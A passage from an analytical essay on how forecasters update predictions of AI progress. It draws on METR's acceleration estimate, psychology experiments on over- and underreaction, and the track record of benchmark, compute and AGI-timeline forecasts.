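| Exponential growth in how much AI helps staff | Mid-2028 | Employees' own estimates are accurate |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 | Automation adds no further speed |
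| Research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The effect of each point keeps growing |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain a runaway acceleration |
| The project's own model, filtered | February 2027 | AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 |

The dates agree closely partly because the methods share evidence. Several use figures from Anthropic or estimates by its employees, and others depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be mostly catching up, several of these dates will become later at once.

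The filtered model needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues kept the old model, discarded every simulated future in which AI's contribution didn't match METR's estimate, and took the median date of the rest. This treats the 1.7 as a fact, although METR's range for the total acceleration goes down to 1.3. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it removed futures in which progress was accelerating even faster.

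An uncertain measurement should change the odds without eliminating any future completely. Suppose there are only two possibilities: a real speed-up of about 1.7, with a 4% prior probability, and a small one, with 96%. Suppose also that METR would report something like 1.7 in 80% of the fast cases. If it would mistakenly do so in 10% of the slow cases too, the probability of the fast case rises to

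(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

If it would make that mistake in only 2% of the slow cases, the answer is 63%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the revision depends mainly on how easily METR could have been wrong, and the redactions make that hard to judge.

A result this unlikely is also evidence against the model, which gave it a probability of under 4%. Suppose a forecaster had initially put a 20% chance on the model being badly wrong, and a 30% chance on a speed-up of 1.7 if it was, instead of 4%. If the speed-up is real, the probability that the model is badly wrong rises to 65%. Filtering the model's simulations doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining ones follow the same rules. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions in the time they had.

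Mowshowitz thought many of these revisions were late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that their research was speeding up. Mowshowitz made only small changes to his forecasts in November because he had made the large ones earlier. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

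He also thought some people were now going too far. In a later post on the reactions to METR's report, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and objected to treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. The two complaints are compatible, because someone can ignore a series of company statements for months and then give too much weight to the first outside report that confirms them.

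Forecasters can check whether they are updating too late by asking how they expect the next report to change their forecast. Suppose that on November 4 a forecaster thought there was a 70% chance that METR would find a large acceleration. They would put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at 50% if it did and 10% if it didn't. Their forecast that day should already have been 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. If they were still at 10% and moved to 50% after the report, 28 of the 40 points were a late correction, and only 12 were a response to the news.

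## What experiments show about how people weigh news against background

Mowshowitz complained that in 2026 some forecasters changed their minds too late and others then changed them too much. Psychologists have documented both errors since the 1960s. In some experiments people barely change their estimates when they should change them a lot, and in others they draw strong conclusions from a few observations. Which error people make depends partly on the kind of evidence they see.

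### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation based on the difference between the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer. They found that people focus on strength and pay too little attention to weight, so they are overconfident when evidence is striking but flimsy and underconfident when it is solid but unspectacular.

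Massey and Wu (2005) retell an example in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and people have to say which side. One person sees 4 heads in 5 flips, and another sees 32 heads in 60. Only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters, because each extra head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 70/30. That difference is 3 in the short run, which gives a 93% probability that the coin favours heads, and 4 in the long run, which gives 97%. People nevertheless find the short run more convincing.

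A single model far above the trend is like the short run of coin flips. Suppose prediction errors are independent and typically 2.6 ECI points. A release that beats the trend by 6 points is 2.3 standard errors above it. If six releases each beat the trend by 3 points, their average is 2.8 standard errors above it. The six releases are better evidence that the trend line is too low, but the single release will get more attention.

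In draft studies attached to Tversky's 1990 report under the same title, 111 students gave probabilities for twelve events in the following two weeks, such as football results and television ratings. Their average confidence was 77%, but they were right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted their own answers to an opinion poll a couple of months later. They were slightly underconfident, at 81% against an accuracy of 87%, even though they knew much more about themselves than about football results. Weather forecasters are an exception to the usual overconfidence, and they find out the next day whether it rained, while someone who forecasts ECI for 2031 has to wait five years.

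### Detecting a change of regime

Massey and Wu designed a task that closely resembles the search for a trend break. A computer draws coloured balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Participants see only the balls. After each draw, they state the probability that the switch has happened, and they earn more for accurate answers.

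The experimenters varied how easy the bins were to tell apart and how likely a switch was before each draw. The two colours were mixed 60/40 (the hardest to tell apart), 75/25 or 90/10 (the easiest), and the chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20%. These numbers stayed on the screen throughout, so participants had everything they needed to calculate the right answer.

The numbers matter a great deal. Suppose the first ball is blue. With 60/40 bins and a 2% chance of a switch, the probability that the computer has switched is

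(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) = 3%.

With 90/10 bins and a 20% chance, the same calculation gives 69%. The participants responded more strongly in the second situation, but not by enough. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the signal and not enough to the process that produces it.

People should therefore overreact most when signals are noisy and changes are rare, and underreact most when signals are precise and changes are frequent. This predicts only how reactions compare across conditions. In the first study, with 40 participants, a blue ball typically justified raising the probability by 16 points, and people raised it by 8. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, though generally by more when signals were precise and changes frequent.

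In another study, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball. On the whole they overreacted, changing their predictions 42% more often than they should have. They should have started predicting blue when the probability of a switch passed 50%. In the noisiest and most stable condition they started at 11% on average, while in the most precise and least stable one they waited until 90%.

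Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities start from their previous number and adjust it too little, whereas people choosing between two colours can't make small adjustments. If this carries over to AI, asking "has progress accelerated, yes or no?" after every release encourages overreaction, and asking for a probability is safer.

A third study tested whether random mistakes could explain the pattern. It used sequences of balls chosen so that the correct answer was nearly the same in every condition, and system neglect still appeared. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* used a similar task and found that people overestimated the chance of a change when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

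### Which condition AI releases resemble

If the rate of progress doubled from 14 ECI points a year, a release one quarter later should score about 3.5 points above the old trend. With the same typical error of 2.6 points, about 75% of scores would fall more than halfway from the old trend to the new one if the rate had doubled, and about 25% would if it had not. A single release is therefore about as informative as one ball from the 75/25 bins. For a 50% increase in the rate, the figures are 63% and 37%, close to those in the noisiest condition.

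The frequency of changes is harder to estimate. The frontier trend has clearly broken once since March 2023, in 2024, and may have broken a second time. One or two breaks in about fifteen quarters means a 7–13% chance per quarter, in the middle of Massey and Wu's range. But one or two events are too few for a reliable estimate, and the cost records of other technologies suggest that trends usually last longer than this rate implies.

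On these numbers, AI releases fall near the middle of the grid, and closer to the noisy, stable corner if the change is modest. Forecasters are therefore probably more prone to overreact to one release than to a run of them. After four or five releases on a new trend line, the evidence is precise and underreaction becomes the greater risk. The same forecaster could easily overreact to Claude Fable 5.2 and then underreact to the models that follow it.

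The comparison is still arguable, partly because AI forecasters have to guess the odds that the students knew. A high score can also come from a level shift, which the experiment didn't include, so a release is a noisier signal of a trend break than the 75/25 figure implies. Motives also differ, and Massey and Wu point out that someone with a stake in the old regime may be slower to see that it has ended.

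### Weak signals and strong ones

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found a similar pattern even when nothing is changing. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, they start from the idea that people know which way to revise a belief but not exactly how far. People overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence in several settings, including abstract experiments and sports betting markets.

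*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* describes a mechanism that would produce this. People learn from experience how informative evidence usually is, and they adjust that estimate only partly to the case at hand. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, and typical evidence is 3 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The forecaster treats the strength of every new item as halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between its real strength and that of typical evidence.

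| Real strength of the evidence | Correct new probability | Forecaster's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as likely if true | 55% | 65% |
| 19 times as likely if true | 95% | 88% |

An ordinary release, such as Claude Fable 5 with its residual of 0.7 points, is weak evidence about the trend. In the earlier worked example, the second high score was 109 times as likely under a doubled rate as under a level shift, which is very strong evidence for the doubled rate. A forecaster with this bias would respond too much to the ordinary release and too little to the second high score.

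Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that people mostly overreact when forecasting economic and financial series but mostly underreact in laboratory inference tasks. Overreaction is more common in long-range forecasts and in series where shocks fade quickly, while underreaction is more common in short-range forecasts and persistent series. For a five-year forecast of ECI, the long range suggests overreaction, but the persistence of AI capability suggests underreaction. A forecaster can still compare how much a release changed their one-year and five-year forecasts. If the five-year forecast rose by much more, they have raised the slope, perhaps without meaning to.

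### Extending a curve by eye

People also misjudge the background trend itself when it is exponential. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed participants an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. They underestimated more when the series grew faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it helped. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, tested a representative sample of Americans and estimated that about a third ignored compounding completely.

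Suppose a time horizon has risen from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours over the past year. Someone who adds the latest gain of 4 hours every four months predicts 20 hours a year from now and 32 in two years. Continued doubling would give 64 and 512. This mistake mostly disappears on a logarithmic scale such as ECI's, so it is a bigger problem in forecasts of time horizons, chip supply or spending.

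People make a smaller error when they continue a rising straight line by eye. They tend to flatten it, which psychologists call trend damping. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, argued that people have adapted to a world in which steep trends usually level off. They rejected the explanation that people start from the last point and don't move far enough from it, because people drew shallow slopes too steep.

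If so, damping can be sensible, and statisticians sometimes do it on purpose. In the method that Gardner and McKenzie published in 1985, each future year's gain is a fixed fraction φ of the year before, so the total gain after h years is

slope × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h).

With a slope of 14 ECI points a year and a φ of 0.9, damping reduces the one-year gain only from 14 points to 12.6, but the five-year gain from 70 to 52. The structural forecast gave the same 52 points when growth in training compute halved and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling. Damping is therefore a crude allowance for limits the forecaster hasn't modelled. A forecaster who lowers the forecast because of compute and then also flattens the line by eye counts the slowdown twice. Damping would have made a mid-2024 forecast worse, because progress was about to speed up.

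### Frequent, small revisions

Laboratory tasks last minutes, but *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their probabilities often and in small steps. Weaker forecasters tended either to restate their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

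Forecasters who made small revisions owed their advantage to better first forecasts. Their revisions were small partly because they were skilled enough to start near the right answer, which left less to correct. A forecaster who starts with a bad estimate and revises it cautiously will stay wrong for longer. For AI, this is a reason to put effort into the initial trend forecast and to revise it even after ordinary releases, if only by a point.

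### Measuring whether someone moves too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how to detect overreaction without knowing what the right forecast was. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

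Two coin tosses illustrate this. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then to 100% or down to 0%, a movement of 0.3125 either way. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty the tosses remove.

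The general proof takes one line. If a probability moves from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The average of p′ must equal p, because otherwise the forecaster would already expect to be wrong in a known direction. The right-hand side therefore averages zero. It is positive when a probability moves back towards 50%, so excess movement over many forecasts means the forecaster keeps abandoning earlier conclusions.

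Take a forecaster whose probability of an acceleration goes from 30% to 50%, 35%, 55% and 40% over four releases. The movement is

0.2² + 0.15² + 0.2² + 0.15² = 0.125.

After all these revisions, the forecaster's uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24, which looks like overreaction to every release.

One such path proves little, because the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of two politicians who take turns speaking until one makes a gaffe and loses the election. If each has a one-in-four chance of a gaffe per turn, the first speaker's chance of winning is 43% before speaking and 57% after a turn without a gaffe. A rational observer's estimate will keep swinging between these two figures until someone slips. The eventual gaffe then removes all the uncertainty at once, which restores the equality on average.

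By their formula, a single path that starts at 30% would need a total movement of about 2.5 to be suspicious at the 5% level. This forecaster would take about 80 revisions to move that much. For their main test, which combines many forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3. Each question that starts at 30% has an expected movement of 0.21, so a forecaster would need to follow about fifteen of them until the answers are known.

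Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters and 291 events from the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% too much. This tendency was fairly stable. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, or 1% excluding very small trades.

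Excess movement of 20% in people's beliefs could come from overweighting news or from underweighting what they knew before. In the authors' simulations, the beliefs of a person who treated each signal as 15% stronger than it was moved 16% too much. The beliefs of a person who gave earlier beliefs 95% of their proper weight at every update moved 14% too much. The second mistake is much smaller but has nearly as large an effect, because the person loses some of the background at every update. With a new model every few weeks, a forecaster can repeat that mistake many times.

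### Predictable updating

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same principle to AI in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023). People may accept in the abstract that very capable systems are coming, yet expect to feel much more worried once they see one. If they think the later worry will be justified, they should be more worried already. Similarly, a forecaster who expected METR to find an acceleration should have revised their forecast before the report came out.

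The principle also limits how often people should change their minds by a large amount. Someone who puts the probability of a trend break at 10% can give at most a 20% chance to that estimate ever reaching 50%, since otherwise the average of their future estimates would be above 10%.

The movement test is poor at finding this mistake. In one simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, people started at a probability of 60% when they should have started at 50%, then updated correctly. With 100 series of forecasts, the movement test detected the error 6% of the time, hardly more than by chance. Checking whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time. Forecasters who suspect that they always revise in the same direction are therefore better off averaging their past revisions, keeping the plus and minus signs.

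A sound forecast can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some milestone will arrive before a deadline, including a 5% chance that it arrives next quarter. If the quarter passes without it, the probability falls to 0.25 / 0.95, or about 26%. The forecast has a 95% chance of falling by this small amount and a 5% chance of jumping to 100%, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 30%.

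## What the record of AI forecasts shows

The claim that forecasters give slow trends too little weight can mean three things. They may underestimate steady growth in capability, so that results keep exceeding their forecasts. They may overreact to releases and move their predicted dates back and forth. Or they may neglect structural inputs, such as the time it takes to build a data centre. Past forecasts are a good test of the first version but only a limited test of the other two.

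### Benchmark forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
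|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' ranges, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, used software without that limit and still estimated only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would pass 50.3% by 2026.

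The most famous miss in AI forecasting, on the MATH benchmark, came from a sudden jump rather than a steady trend that people underestimated. Forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7%, but a single model, Google's Minerva, reached 50.3%. Google published that result on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast would have been too high. Anyone extending the trend line would also have missed the jump.

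Some forecasters learned quickly. Steinhardt registered his own predictions in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the next MATH record, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU record at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, when combining two published models would already have scored 74.2% by Steinhardt's estimate.

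The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 put similar questions to 169 people. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
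|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look much better here, but they may just have been more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

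The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

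GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the test set, while the median expert had expected about two. Before GPT-5.2, the leading models had solved one problem each, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The forecast was clearly too low. The result looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out how small the test set was, and each extra problem was worth nearly seven percentage points.

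### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
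| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of all frontier companies | Todd: $225 billion | Not settled, possibly too high |

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is higher than the 33% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for GPT-5.2, but both are well above Todd's forecast. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, and the best models nearly reached it more than three years early.

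AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea, so even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores wouldn't have corrected his estimate.

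### Too much weight on the long-run trend

Todd explains that his forecasts were too slow because he gave the long-run trend too much weight, which is not the mistake forecasters are usually accused of. In early 2025 he knew that progress had sped up in 2024 but not whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one. Progress then continued at the faster pace.

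METR's later estimates show how far off a compromise between the long-run and recent growth rates can be. Time horizons grew 3.6-fold a year since 2019 and about 17-fold a year since 2024. The halfway rate on a logarithmic scale is 7.8-fold a year. If growth continued at the recent rate, a forecast using the halfway rate would be too low by a factor of about three after 18 months.

The compromise was still reasonable. If a forecaster thinks two trends are equally likely to continue, a forecast between them makes sense even though it will be wrong whichever one does. The same acceleration drove the scores on all these benchmarks, so Todd's five misses are closer to one surprise than to five independent ones, which makes them weaker evidence of bias.

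His other mistake was to think in percentage points. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for ECI, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Epoch's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives FrontierMath scores of 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Adding the same number of points again gives 79% for the end of 2026, while multiplying the odds by the same factor again gives 96%, which is much closer to what happened.

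But a forecaster who started from o3's announced score of 24% would get only 60% by the second method. Choosing where the trend starts can introduce a larger error than plotting scores on the right scale removes. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

The XPT offers some direct support for trusting trends. Individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of all their forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both algorithms looked good because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on MATH or MMLU.

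### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Not everyone underestimated AI. At the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
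| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

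Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents were unusual, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But that doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because those who expected it to happen later did just as well.

Survey respondents underestimated revenue by the largest proportion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19 billion, well short of the result. On Cybench, some respondents based their forecasts on the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its trend, and others expected companies to hide high scores for fear of scrutiny.

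*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the progress predicted for one year would take about 18 months. They later raised this estimate to 75%, then revised it to 70–90%. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

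*AI 2027*'s accuracy on time horizons depends on which forecast is scored. Real progress was 66% as fast as the curve in its published graph, which contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as a central path from the authors' April 2025 forecasting model that moves at the scenario's speed. The scenario described what the authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so they expected reality to fall somewhat behind it.

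Famous predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades what it calls the "loudest public predictions about AI", had resolved five by September. It counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny and chosen for prominence, so it is weak evidence about people who forecast carefully. Todd is less harsh on company leaders and thinks that whatever they promise within six months usually takes six to eighteen.

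### What benchmark questions leave out

Most scored AI forecasts are about benchmarks, which makes AI forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Researchers build benchmarks around tasks that models can't do yet but might soon, and companies then work to raise the scores. A record score can also only rise. Questions about adoption, politics or the cost of equipment have none of these features.

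Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had been settled. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures were also slightly high, though chance could explain that.

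Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmark progress, but didn't assume it would keep doing so, because forecasters had probably learned from the experience. The crowd also did worse than usual on these questions, giving the true answer on average about 1.6 times the probability that a uniform guess would have given, compared with 4.5 times for all such questions on the site. This may be partly because many of these questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer.

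Todd's record has the same split. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Nardo (2026) similarly argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, but those about politics and culture mostly didn't. People also reread that essay because it turned out well, and they don't check the predictions in forgotten essays from the same year.

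### How AGI dates moved around releases

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a useful test of whether forecasters overreact, because people revise them often. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

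ChatGPT may not explain all of the 13-year shift in the forecast, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, because the sample also changed. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals. The wording of the question had a far larger effect than the passing year. The 2047 forecast was for when machines would be better at every task. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey when all occupations would be fully automatable, which sounds like almost the same question, the answer was 2116, 69 years later.

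Moving the date earlier may also have been correct. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the milestone forecasts in AI Impacts' survey with what happened. Researchers had expected that in 2026 AI would give good answers to questions with no single correct answer, and it did so in 2022. An AI wrote a passable high-school history essay in 2023, the year they had expected. Someone who sees several milestones arrive on time or early has good reason to move the remaining dates earlier.

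The Metaculus community's date for general AI moved much further, from mid-2057 to October 2031 within one year, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023. About three years later, on July 26, 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gave October 2032, so the date had moved back by only one year. If most of the original 26-year shift had been overreaction, the date should have drifted back towards the 2050s as the excitement faded.

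In between, the forecast date for AGI moved later during 2025 even though benchmark scores kept rising. These are compatible, because forecast dates also move later as time passes without AGI. If the chance of AGI arriving each year stays constant, the date moves one year later for every year that passes. Metaculus's question also requires robotic skills, which neither ECI nor METR's time horizon measures.

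FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found the same reversal among individual forecasters. Most had moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, the AI Futures Project, Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Todd, among those compared, moved his earlier. Everyone who published a new date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

Overreaction would produce frequent reversals, but these forecasters also had some real news in both directions. In August 2025, GPT-5 ruled out some of the fastest scenarios, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a much longer time horizon than expected. The forecasters also read each other's forecasts, so ten people who change direction together don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. A count of people who revised their dates also leaves out anyone who saw the same news and decided not to.

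The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids the problem of changing samples by comparing the same participants' answers over time. The eighth LEAP survey repeated a question from the first, held in the summer of 2025, and participants now expected AI to have a larger impact. Their AGI dates remained distant, with a median of 2050 among experts who assumed AGI would arrive this century. Panels like this one would provide a much better test of overreaction if they published their forecasts from just before a major release, a week after it and three months after it. Overreaction would appear as a jump in the second forecast that partly disappeared in the third.

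The Metaculus data contain one hint of overreaction. Prieto cites an earlier analysis which found that Metaculus was less accurate on AI questions where people had updated their forecasts more often, especially when the updates contained little information. People may have been reacting to noise, but they may also update more often on harder questions.

The record also includes a case in which forecasters were right to react strongly to a single release rather than treat it as a noisy outlier. In the first stage of the XPT, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be above 55% in 2024. Many of them hadn't taken Minerva's jump to 50.3% into account. They raised their forecasts sharply once they had, and the best score reached 69.6% by June 2023.

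### Forecasts of compute and efficiency

Forecasters who neglect structural inputs should be poor at predicting spending, chips and data centres. The best-known forecast built from such inputs is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train an AGI, using the human brain as one guide, and projected when companies could afford it. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

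Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Several years before the data-centre boom, she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and by the estimates Astral Codex Ten uses, it tripled every year.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, a 70% gain in efficiency a year. She assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve at a narrow, well-defined task. Later research found much faster gains on harder tasks, where researchers had more left to discover.

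Tom Davidson built on Cotra's model and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports that his original version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while recent data imply about 12-fold. At 12-fold, one year brings as much growth as 2.7 years at the original rate. Correcting this one input would move a milestone that the model put ten years away to less than four years away.

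Other forecasts of inputs have held up fairly well. According to Nardo, Kokotajlo correctly predicted in a 2021 essay that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10^25 operations. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute had mostly grown as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. The largest single training run may have been an exception, since their best guess in February 2026 was that no company had used substantially more compute for one than GPT-4.5 required. Forecasters were better at predicting how much compute companies would have than how companies would use it.

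The Metaculus tournament is the main evidence that people overlook limits on supply, because its forecasters expected more progress in computing than occurred. However, a temporary rise in chip prices caused the largest errors, and Prieto attributes that rise to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Another question concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

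None of these forecasts isolates lead times. Edelman and Ho's argument about lead times has had only a partial test so far, which went against it, and a proper test won't be possible until around 2028.

LEAP will provide another test. Its median expert expected the world's large data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. The International Energy Agency projected 62 to 108. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, so they could be accurate even if AI capacity grew much faster. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 and 2027 can be checked first. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* includes a forecast more directly about AI, the cost of the largest AI experiment by 2030.

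### A verdict on each version

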